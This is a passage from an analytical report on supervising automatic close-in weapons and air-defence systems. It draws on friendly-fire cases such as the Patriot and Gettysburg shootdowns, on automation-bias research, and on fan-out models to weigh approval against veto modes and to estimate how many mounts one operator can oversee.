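The length of the burst also affects whether a supervisor can intervene. Naval Gazing describes a mode for surface targets on the current Phalanx that limits the gun to 50 rounds at a time, with a pause between bursts. Fifty rounds take two-thirds of a second, which is too short to interrupt, but the operator can intervene during the pause. Pausing is less risky against a small boat than against a missile five seconds from the ship.

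Requiring a person to approve the shot does not guarantee that the weapon will fire at the right target either, as the *Yūgiri* accident shows. Crews of longer-range weapons have made similar mistakes. In December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. The Navy blamed this partly on poor training and weak backup on the ship, according to Janes.

### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

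Calculating an error rate for automatic guns requires a count of errors and a count of the occasions when an error could have happened. The public count of errors is poor, and the public has no usable count of the occasions because navies do not publish how many hours their guns spend in automatic mode or how many friendly aircraft pass within range during that time.

The error rate can't be estimated without knowing how many hours the mounts spent in automatic. Suppose that 500 mounts were in service for 30 years and that the burst at the *Missouri* was the only time one of them chose the wrong target while in automatic. If each mount spent one hour a year in automatic, the rate would be one error in 15,000 hours. If each spent 1,000 hours a year, it would be one in 15 million. Captains have described avoiding automatic because they distrust it, so one hour a year can't be ruled out for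 peacetime.

Even with a perfect record of hours, the estimated error rate would span a wide range, because it would rest on a single event. If errors occur independently and at a steady rate, one observed error is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true average of about 0.03 to 5.6 errors over the same period. The upper value is more than 200 times the lower.

The count of errors is probably too low as well. The *Jarrett*'s burst became public after it hit a famous battleship with more than 1,500 people aboard, and there might have been no public account if the rounds had fallen into the sea. Another army that used the same gun was not told about the failed pin abroad. The count also depends on the definition of a close-in weapon. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ship Accidentally Hits Turk Vessel With Missiles* (1992) reports that the carrier *Saratoga* hit a Turkish destroyer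 about three miles away with two Sea Sparrow missiles during a 1992 exercise, in what the Pentagon called "an accidental launching". Including short-range missiles of that kind would bring the count to seven accidents.

Evidence is thinnest for the newest weapons. Published accounts of Ukraine's anti-drone turrets in 2025 and 2026 describe drones shot down, with no well-documented case of a turret hitting a friendly aircraft or a bystander. This is mildly reassuring, but most of the information comes from the makers, the company running the turrets and the air force, and a country at war has good reasons not to publicise its accidents. A short record without errors also proves little. After a run of engagements without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of engagements, again at the 95 per cent level, so a turret with 300 clean engagements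 could still be wrong once in 100. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the figure in Scharre's example, its operators would need about 30,000 clean engagements.

Comparing deaths does not solve the problem, because captains kept their guns out of automatic partly to avoid wrong shots, and that caution may be why there have been so few. Missiles killed 41 people on the *Stark* and the *Hanit*, whose guns were not ready to fire, while wrong shots by guns known or likely to have been in automatic killed one. These figures make automatic mode look safer, but they might be quite different if every ship ran its guns in automatic near busy airports.

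Navies could calculate a useful rate of wrong shots from records they already have or could easily keep. They would need the number of hours each mount spends in stand-by, manual and automatic modes, and how much friendly traffic was in range during those hours. They would also need to count every wrong shot, including those that hit nothing, and to separate exercises from combat, because exercises deliberately put friendly aircraft and ships near the targets.

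The Phalanx's recommendations in manual mode could supply the most valuable data without any risk. Each recommendation to shoot at a friendly aircraft, helicopter or cloud of chaff is a mistake the gun would probably have made in automatic. A navy that logged these recommendations and the operators' responses would soon have far more than six cases. It would have to allow for the fact that captains choose manual when more friendly aircraft are nearby, so the log would exaggerate how often the gun errs in the open sea. The log would also show how often operators approved shots they should have refused.

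## How often human supervisors catch the machine's errors

A supervisor makes an automatic weapon safer only by noticing a wrong target in time and intervening. Someone watching might have prevented two of the known gun accidents, but two cases are too few to show how often real crews catch errors. The evidence is better for longer-range air defence missiles. Their crews usually had more time than a sailor at a Phalanx panel, and investigators later worked out what the screens showed and what people believed.

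Accident records overrepresent supervisors' failures, because when a supervisor correctly refuses a shot, there is no accident to investigate. The records can show why people miss errors, but not how often they do. The rates come from laboratory experiments in which researchers plant errors and count how many people find them.

### A British Tornado mistaken for a missile

The Patriot is a U.S. Army system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. He describes a semi-automatic mode, which is the same as approval mode, and an automatic mode, which is the same as veto mode.

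Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles as two British Tornado jets returned from a mission over Iraq. When the second jet began its descent, the crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. The system sent the jet an identification request and received no reply. A Patriot missile then destroyed the jet, killing both airmen.

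The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The computer recognised missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the kinds Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The jet's identification equipment also had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the crew didn't know about.

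The Patriot crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that knowing more about the air traffic would have made them more likely to recognise the jet as friendly.

Accounts of how long the Patriot crew had to decide differ widely. The inquiry gives about one minute. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, gives less than a minute and adds that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but this runs from the computer's classification to the jet's destruction and so includes the missile's flight. The inquiry's figure is the best supported, because its members had the wreckage,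 the jet's data recorder and statements from both countries' witnesses. One minute is about four times as long as a Phalanx operator has against a subsonic missile.

The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, even if they had not spotted the mistake. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had been a missile. The crew had followed rules that allowed them to fire at a friendly jet. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence.

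### A second look that did not work

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a person to double-check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had the batteries leave their computers in automatic but put the launchers on standby. The system could then choose a target but couldn't fire at it until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

In early April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired by itself. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot was killed.

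The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic or forgot under pressure. Commanders had added a human check without making sure the person doing it knew what his order would trigger. The same danger exists with any weapon whose standby setting stops the computer from firing at a target it has already selected.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the warning signs were much easier to see afterwards. Thomas Ricks wrote in a 2004 press report, copied in the AI Incident Database, that military investigators blamed operators at two Patriot batteries.

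The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley says this effectively put the Patriot out of action against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done.

### Why the crews trusted the Patriot

The general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry files, interviewing people and watching crews train. It concluded that the causes of the errors dated from years before the operators sat down at the screen.

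The designers had automated most of the job without working out whether people could do what was left. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that the training courses and firing procedures did not reflect this. After the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, its crews learned to trust it without question. Their training consisted largely of drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the crews' ability to keep track of aircraft.

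Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had a reason to see the shootdowns as proof he was right. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view. It found that the Patriot's operating method was "largely automatic" and that operators had been trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but this war had nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

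Trusting the computer worked well against the targets it was built for. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable, and none of the missiles did any damage.

By Hawley's count, U.S. units carried out 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were at friendly aircraft. Measured against the number of flights, the rate was about one in 20,000. A commander planning an air campaign may care more about the rate per flight, but an operator deciding whether to doubt the computer needs the rate per engagement, because it shows how often a recommendation to fire is wrong.

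### When the people made the error

The Aegis combat system on the cruiser *Vincennes* recorded the important facts correctly. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's reports with the Aegis data. The data showed that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but people in the combat information centre had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

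The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people aboard the aircraft. Fogarty thought that stress and a fixed idea of what was happening had led the crew to misread their data. They were already in a fight, had received warnings about Iranian F-14s and expected an attack.

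The ship's displays also contributed to the error. The large ones did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from smaller screens and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing. *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on military accidents, uses the *Vincennes* as one of four cases in which problems with buying and developing software contributed to an accident. Still, the correct altitude was available to the crew members who reported that the aircraft was descending.

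A count of only the errors that a supervisor might catch is incomplete, because supervisors can also add errors. For example, a crew that expects an attack may approve a shot that the computer's data don't support.

The *Gettysburg*, another American cruiser, shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time. Houthi forces had just sent drones and anti-ship missiles towards the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and her escorts. This time both the people and the equipment were at fault. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy investigation released a year later, the ship's friend-or-foe system wasn't working and the sailors on watch did not know it. The data link that shared aircraft positions had been failing for weeks.

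The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing over at about this time. The cruiser had also reduced her radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the surveillance aircraft overhead was faulty. Returning Navy jets therefore appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

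The cruiser fired a missile at one jet, whose two crew members ejected, and about a minute later fired at a second jet. The second missile missed by one or two aircraft lengths. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The investigation found that the battle watch captain, the officer monitoring events for the group, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that other people called for a cease-fire but were not heard or were ignored.

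Scharre argues that even a supervisor who misses the first wrong shot can prevent the next. On the *Gettysburg*, a person might have had a minute to do so, and failed. Patriot commanders had more than a week between the shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18, and their new safeguard didn't work either. One hint of better supervision is that the *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, though the published accounts do not explain why.

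The investigators held the captain mainly responsible. They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him regain a clear one, and that the information available to him did not justify the shot. They also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too heavily on the ship's technology and failed to voice concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

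Both cruisers had a fully staffed combat information centre and several officers who could have objected. Extra people help only if they have different information from the person about to fire or are willing to question what everyone else believes.

### Experiments on attention and trust

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the British psychologist Norman Mackworth described the classic experiment on long watches, which he ran after the Royal Air Force found that its radar operators were missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one a second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour, about 26 per cent in the second, and only slightly more after that.

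Mackworth's volunteers still caught about three-quarters of the signals at the end of two hours, but that rate may not apply to a sailor beside a close-in gun. The sailor may wait months for a signal, while the volunteers had one every two or three minutes on average. The volunteers also had nothing to interpret, since a double jump was always a signal.

People find it harder to notice errors in a machine that usually works. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to notice when the system missed a fault. They caught about 33 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when its reliability alternated between high and low.

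In a second experiment, volunteers with no other task caught the failures much more reliably. This is some of the best evidence for a dedicated operator, because it suggests that other duties cause many of the missed failures. The operator assigned to the *Stark*'s Phalanx also ran a radar console. But the experiment's sessions were short, and a person with no other duty on a real ship would face the boredom that Mackworth studied.

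Automation bias can also stop people from using information they can see. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with accurate gauges. Some also had a computer aid that failed to report certain events. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of these events, compared with only 59 per cent for those with it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, most students took it.

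A sailor may make the first kind of mistake by missing a missile because the gun gives no alarm, and the second by approving a wrong shot because the gun recommends it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the second kind, though they had less contrary evidence than the students did.

Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies how people work with machines, reviewed research of this kind in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that time pressure makes the bias worse because people stop looking for evidence against an answer the computer has already given. She accepted high levels of automation for rigid tasks in which the system rarely fails, but not for changing situations such as military command. Defending against sea-skimming missiles far from other traffic is close to the rigid kind of task, while using the same gun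 near an airport is closer to a changing situation.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger and more varied group of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

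That pattern suggests that brief training courses may make wary beginners overconfident. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with nobody's life at stake, so the result is better evidence of how trust changes with knowledge than of how many wrong shots a trained crew would approve.

In these experiments, supervisors caught between about a third and nearly all of the machine's errors, depending on how reliable the machine seemed, what else they were doing and whether there was a clear sign of the error. A navy therefore can't simply adopt the catch rate from any one experiment, and planners have little support for assuming that a supervisor will catch nearly everything or nothing.

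### When a second look is worth the delay

Even a supervisor who misses half the errors may be worth having. It depends on how many errors there are to catch and how much the delay costs. For the targets at which a weapon is about to fire, requiring approval pays if:

Share that are not hostile × share of those the person catches × harm of a wrong shot > share that are hostile × chance that the delay lets one through × harm of a hit

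In an invented example, 1 per cent of the targets are not hostile, the person catches half of these, and a wrong shot does ten times as much harm as a hit on the ship. The left side is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.05. If the delay lets through 2 per cent of the hostile targets, the right side is 0.99 × 0.02 × 1, or about 0.02, so review is worthwhile. If the delay lets through 10 per cent, the right side rises to about 0.1 and review does more harm than good.

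With these numbers, review stops being worthwhile when the delay lets through more than about 5 per cent. At the original 2 per cent, the person needs to catch only a fifth of the errors to make review worthwhile. Whether to use review therefore depends much more on whether there is time than on whether the supervisor is especially good. It also depends on the relative harm of a wrong shot and a hit. A captain who considered them equally bad would reject review in both examples.

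The share of non-hostile targets can change the answer just as easily. If it rises from 1 to 5 per cent because the ship has moved closer to an airport, the left side rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and review is worthwhile even when the delay lets through 10 per cent of the missiles. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war were against non-hostile targets. At that share, with a person who catches half the errors and equal harm on both sides, review would have been worthwhile as long as the delay let through less than about 11 per cent of the missiles. Eleven engagements are too few to establish the true share, but they suggest that the example's 1 per cent may be too low where many friendly aircraft are flying.

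The formula leaves out the chance that a cautious person will refuse to fire at a real missile. In the radar experiment by Kaza and colleagues, even someone who followed the decision rules perfectly would have failed to recognise 13 per cent of hostile objects. If an operator refused that share of correct shots, it would add about 0.13 to the right side of the formula, which is more than review could gain in the first example even if the person caught every error. Operators who are unsure may lean towards firing, as the crews of the Patriot and the *Gettysburg* did. They would then refuse fewer correct shots, but they would also catch fewer errors.

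In veto mode, the gun fires unless the supervisor stops it, so supervision adds no delay and does harm only when the supervisor stops a correct shot. A supervisor with a veto is therefore worth having even if they catch very few of the gun's errors, provided that the ship can spare the sailor. But they may catch almost none on the first shot at a fast target.

### Whether training and better displays help

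Defenders of human supervision can reply that the Patriot and *Gettysburg* incidents show what happens when armed forces prepare people badly. The crews lacked practice with false alarms, didn't know that important equipment had failed, and worked where people seldom challenged the system or one another, all of which can change.

In an experiment, volunteers whose automatic system went through bad spells caught more than twice as many failures as those whose system worked steadily. Crews could get the same experience from exercises in which the computer is sometimes wrong. *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998), edited by Cannon-Bowers and Salas, describes research that the U.S. Navy began after the *Vincennes* incident. In that research, teams that had practised sharing information and checking one another performed better in simulated air attacks.

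Results from the Patriot are less encouraging. The Army changed the software, added warnings about misclassification to the training and taught operators to question the computer's conclusions. It also tried a new command post, modelled on a warship's combat information centre, because it no longer thought that two people in a van could safely make firing decisions alone. Hawley watched a unit prepare for a test of these changes in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its training events but did not reach the required level of skill. During the test, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent".

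Eleven years later, Hawley reported that such errors still occurred in tests, especially in situations the crew had not practised. He accepted that the Army now acknowledged the system could be wrong. But the Army had not lengthened the training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. This is strong evidence that a few extra lessons aren't enough, but weaker evidence against thorough training, which Hawley thought the Army had not tried.

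Better information may help supervisors catch more errors than closer attention would. However closely the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado watched the screen, they would have seen the symbol for a missile, because the screen showed them the computer's conclusion. A link to someone who knew where the British jets were would have given them a reason to doubt it. On a ship, the camera on the current Phalanx and a shared picture of friendly aircraft serve the same purpose. The crew also needs a clear warning when that shared picture is out of date, which the *Gettysburg*'s watch didn't have.

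The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives, according to The War Zone. One of the faults in the friend-or-foe system also affected other ships. The Navy has not published any measure of whether crews now catch more errors.

Authority to object matters too. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes of the *Gettysburg* shootdown. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and stepping in if necessary, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group, so its crew had little chance to get to know the people whose aircraft they were protecting.

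Hawley also warns that operators who trust the system too little can interfere with it during a saturation attack. He wants crews to learn from experience which situations the computer handles well and which need a closer look. Such judgement takes long practice, and the Army was reassigning its Patriot operators before they had developed it.

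## How many mounts one person can oversee

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can run with a measure called fan-out, which depends on how long each machine can go without attention and how long an operator must spend on it each time. Fan-out is an average over time, so it may overstate how many close-in guns one person can oversee. It suggests one person could oversee dozens, because each gun needs very little attention on a quiet night. But the guns do nearly all their firing in a few seconds, when several targets may arrive together.

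### Fan-out

According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), Olsen and Goodrich proposed fan-out in 2003 to work out how many robots of the same kind one operator could run effectively at once. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up.

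Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Dividing the time a robot can work alone by the time it then needs from the operator gives the number of other robots the operator can attend to in between, and adding 1 counts the first robot. If a robot can run alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to five others and return to the first just as it starts to need help, so the fan-out is six.

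Suppose someone has to check each close-in mount for 10 seconds every 10 minutes to make sure it is working and in the right mode. The neglect time is then 590 seconds and the fan-out is 60, so one person could oversee 15 times as many mounts as the most heavily equipped aircraft carrier has.

Checking 60 such mounts would take one operator the whole 10 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly when operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Keeping to that limit would reduce the number of mounts to 42.

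Queueing theory helps explain why problems start well before the operator runs out of time. In the simplest model, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is the average request length multiplied by the ratio of the operator's busy time to free time. If requests average 10 seconds, the average wait is 10 seconds when the operator is busy half the time, 23 seconds at 70 per cent and 90 seconds at 90 per cent.

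### Time lost to waiting and not noticing

Cummings and Mitchell argue that the original formula gives too high a number because it leaves out the time that machines spend waiting for the operator. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Adding both kinds of delay gives a lower estimate:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

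If each of the mounts above waited an average of 20 seconds for its check, the fan-out would fall from 60 to about 21.

The operator also loses time when switching between machines, because they have to remember what the next one was doing and work out what has changed. Cummings and Mitchell count this lost time as part of the interaction time. They could not measure it separately, since their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood its situation.

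The test of the corrected formula used 12 people, nine of whom were officers or officer trainees. Nine of the 12 had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. Each person supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and the other with 13.

Three participants used each of the four versions of the display. The most basic listed the drones' schedules in a table, and the second showed them as a timeline. The third also marked upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to reschedule. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

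Most of the lost time came from problems that nobody had noticed. These delays averaged 264 seconds, while on average drones waited 35 seconds for their turn and the operator took 82 seconds to deal with them. Including the delays lowered the estimated number of drones one operator could control in the busier session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The drop was smallest in veto mode, where the drones needed the least help.

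The display that suggested schedule changes did not work as intended. People kept trying to improve the schedule and failed to notice drones that needed attention. A weapon display that suggests ways to divide targets among the mounts could cause the same problem.

Three people are too few for a reliable comparison of the displays. The finding that most of the delay came from unnoticed problems is stronger, because it held in both the quieter and the busier sessions. It suggests that a clear alarm may save a weapon crew more time than a quicker way to press the approval button.

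The participants also had to plan routes and schedules, which a gun crew doesn't do. But they had 30 seconds to veto a shot, and a drone they neglected might circle until they came back to it.

### Experiments with missiles and drones

Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 U.S. Navy personnel on a simulated control station for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. The participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, redirected them to urgent targets and answered messages. With 16 missiles, they did worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation.

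The messages distracted participants more than the experimenters had expected. Cummings reports in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* that many participants kept answering questions in a chat window when a missile urgently needed a new target, even though the experimenters had repeatedly told them that chat was the least important task. Those who were still answering more than ten seconds after an alert tended to have lower overall scores, though the correlation was only moderate and Cummings called the analysis exploratory.

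A Tomahawk can fly more than 1,000 miles, which takes over an hour, so an operator who answers a message first will often still have time to redirect the missile. Someone supervising close-in weapons may have 12 seconds to decide about a target, and spending ten seconds answering the bridge would use up nearly all of that time.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine experiments on how many vehicles one person could handle. People managed about four or five drones when they had to approve the drones' proposals. The largest numbers, eight to 12, came from studies with more automation, which the paper associated with systems that act unless the operator vetoes the action.

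Veto mode is a doubtful explanation for the highest number, because the reviewers' table lists the 12 Tomahawks as flying themselves but needing a person to approve each new target. Relieving people of navigation may have helped as much as removing the need for approval. Operators of a close-in mount already have no navigation to do, because the mount stays on its ship or site. The reviewers also warn that they assigned the levels of automation themselves, after the experiments, and that most of the studies had no common measure of good performance.

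Approval worked better than veto when people supervised up to four simulated drones in experiments by Ruff and colleagues. According to the review, people using approval performed best, were most aware of the situation and trusted the system most. Having to approve each action probably kept them informed about what the drones were doing. But approval also creates more work as the number of drones grows, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that it can overwhelm the operator.

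People can also keep up with the work by checking less. Dunlap, whose experiments the review also covers, tested operators with four, six and eight combat drones and found that they had got used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals". With more automation, they attacked more things that were not targets. The final design allowed four drones per person. A count of how many proposals each operator could process would not have revealed this automation bias.

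*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a more recent study of experienced operators, found that one person could monitor the health and status of up to 15 unmanned aircraft but could control the missions and equipment of no more than three. For close-in weapons, monitoring is closer to watching for a mount that has malfunctioned, and mission control is closer to judging its targets, so the two jobs may need quite different operator ratios, even on the same ship.

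In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six professional drone pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore headsets that showed a three-dimensional model of the area with the drones moving through it. The pilots could follow five to ten drones effectively. With more, they stopped trying to keep track of everything and reacted to alerts instead.

Reacting to alerts is reasonable when the machine can detect the fault, such as a low battery. It works badly when a gun has selected a friendly aircraft, because the aircraft has met the gun's criteria for a threat and so triggers no alarm. The inspection drones could also hold position or fly home when they had a problem, which gave the pilots more time.

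In the largest example, a military demonstration in November 2021, one person commanded 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Taranta and colleagues, who built the system at the defence company Northrop Grumman, explain that the operator gave orders to groups and software worked out what each vehicle should do. If an operator commands robots one by one, the effort grows in proportion to their number, and faster if the robots have to coordinate closely. Group orders avoid most of that work. But the operator did not have to judge 174 targets, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how many shots one person can review.

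### Why the average misleads during a raid

Suppose eight targets come into range together, and the operator has 12 seconds to decide about all of them. If each decision takes five seconds, the operator finishes the second after 10 seconds. The third would take until 15 seconds, which is too late, so the operator handles two of the eight.

Eight five-second decisions during an eight-hour watch would take 40 seconds, or about 0.14 per cent of the operator's time, far below the 70 per cent at which performance usually suffers. Fan-out calculations assume that each machine needs help independently of the others. But in a raid, the attacker chooses the moment, and several mounts may need a decision at once.

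Small gaps between targets make a large difference. The table assumes the operator takes five seconds for each decision, never hesitates, and skips any target it is too late to review.

| Time between one target and the next | Targets reviewed, out of eight |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 1 second | 3 |
| 2 seconds | 5 |
| 3 seconds | 6 |
| 4 seconds | 8 |

One operator can therefore review all eight drones if they arrive in a line four seconds apart, but only two if they arrive together. A real operator would do worse. If the operator takes three seconds to notice that the raid has begun, they have time for only one decision when all eight drones arrive together.

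The mounts fire at none of the six unreviewed targets in approval mode, and at as many of them as they can in veto mode.

Whether it is worse to fire on unreviewed targets or to hold fire depends on how many of them are not hostile and on how often the guns stop the ones that are. If a gun stops half of the hostile targets it fires at, and firing at a non-hostile target does ten times as much harm as a hit on the ship, holding fire is better only when more than about 5 per cent of the unreviewed targets are not hostile.

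The mode also affects which targets the operator should look at first. In approval mode, the mounts will not fire without the operator's approval, so the two decisions are most useful on targets that are clearly hostile and about to hit. In veto mode, the mounts will fire at those targets anyway, so the operator should look first at the doubtful ones. A display that always puts the most dangerous target at the top helps in approval mode but may misdirect the operator in veto mode.

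A crew could combine the modes by requiring approval for the first two targets and letting the guns fire at any others unless someone stops them. This would use the operator's time well in a small attack without leaving the ship undefended in a large one. But Xu and colleagues identify mode error, in which a system doesn't behave as its operator expects, as a common failure when control is transferred. Such confusion led a Patriot battery to shoot down a U.S. Navy jet in 2003. A gun that changes mode by itself therefore needs to make the change very obvious to its operator.

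### Counting decisions instead of mounts

The calculation of how many targets one operator could review did not include the number of mounts. One person can make two decisions in 12 seconds on a ship with either two guns or four. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar approach for drone crews that tracks how tasks move through the people and machines.

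The number of mounts still matters because it limits how many approvals are useful. If a ship's only gun can engage just two of the eight targets before they hit, approving the other six achieves nothing. With twenty turrets in range of the same eight targets, all eight approvals could be useful. Adding turrets can therefore make the operator the limiting factor, even though each turret is simple to watch.

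A rough estimate for the busiest moment is:

People needed = number of targets the mounts can engage ÷ decisions one person can make in time

The number of operators needed is the number of targets divided by the number of decisions each person can make in the time available, rounded up. If each person can make two decisions in 12 seconds, eight targets require four people. If earlier detection gave them 24 seconds, each could make four decisions and two people would be enough. Cutting the decision time to three seconds would have the same effect. These are minimums, because operators also spend time on targets they decide not to shoot.

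The estimate assumes that each target needs only one decision. Without a network, several mounts may detect the same missile and each send the operator a request for approval. Two mounts that both detect all eight targets would send 16 requests, and the operator would have to work out which ones referred to the same target. A network can combine the measurements into one track, send one request and choose a mount to fire.

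When a network passes one approval to several mounts, a mistaken approval may cause all of them to fire at the same friendly aircraft. If the network merges a friendly jet and a nearby missile into one track, the operator cannot treat them differently.

A person who only watches for malfunctioning mounts makes fewer decisions than one who judges each target, because a single hold-fire command could stop every mount, however many targets there are. That person could probably oversee more mounts. Experienced operators could monitor 15 aircraft, which offers some support for this, but they were not watching for a fault that could kill someone within a second.

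A ratio such as "one operator for four mounts" leaves out the most important information, which is how the mounts are controlled and how many targets the operator can handle in a given time. "One operator for four networked turrets in approval mode, for up to two targets every 12 seconds" would be more useful, because a commander could see from it when the arrangement will fail, and whether failure means that targets get through or that the turrets fire without review.

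The commander also has to decide what size of raid to prepare for. Suppose that nine raids consist of two targets each and a tenth consists of 20, all arriving together. An operator who can review only two targets per raid will review every target in nine of the ten raids, but only 20 of the 38 targets overall. The other 18 all come in the largest raid, where an attacker who has studied the defence is likely to concentrate its effort.

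Giving one person more mounts can also do more harm than good. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a simulation of combat drones that counted fuel, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. Performance was best with two to four drones per operator and dropped markedly beyond about five. The numbers may differ for guns, but planners could do a similar calculation for turrets by weighing the targets an extra mount would stop against its cost and the reviews its operator would miss.

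### Grouping targets, sharing operators and handing over sectors

Approving targets in groups reduces the number of decisions. If the eight targets form two groups and the operator can judge each group in five seconds, one person can handle all eight. But judging a group properly may take longer than judging one target. At seven seconds per group, the operator would finish only one group in time.

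Approving contacts in groups also increases the chance that one approval includes a friendly aircraft. If each contact has a 1 per cent chance of not being hostile, independently of the others, a group of eight has about an 8 per cent chance of including at least one that isn't. At 5 per cent per contact, the chance rises to about a third. An operator who spots one doubtful contact needs a quick way to remove it from the group. Otherwise, they will have to reject all eight or accept the risk.

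Sharing operators helps when an attack falls on one part of the defence. Suppose four operators each watch a quarter of the sky, and each can handle two targets. If eight targets come from the north, one operator handles two of them while the other three have nothing to do. The four could handle all eight if each could take targets from any direction.

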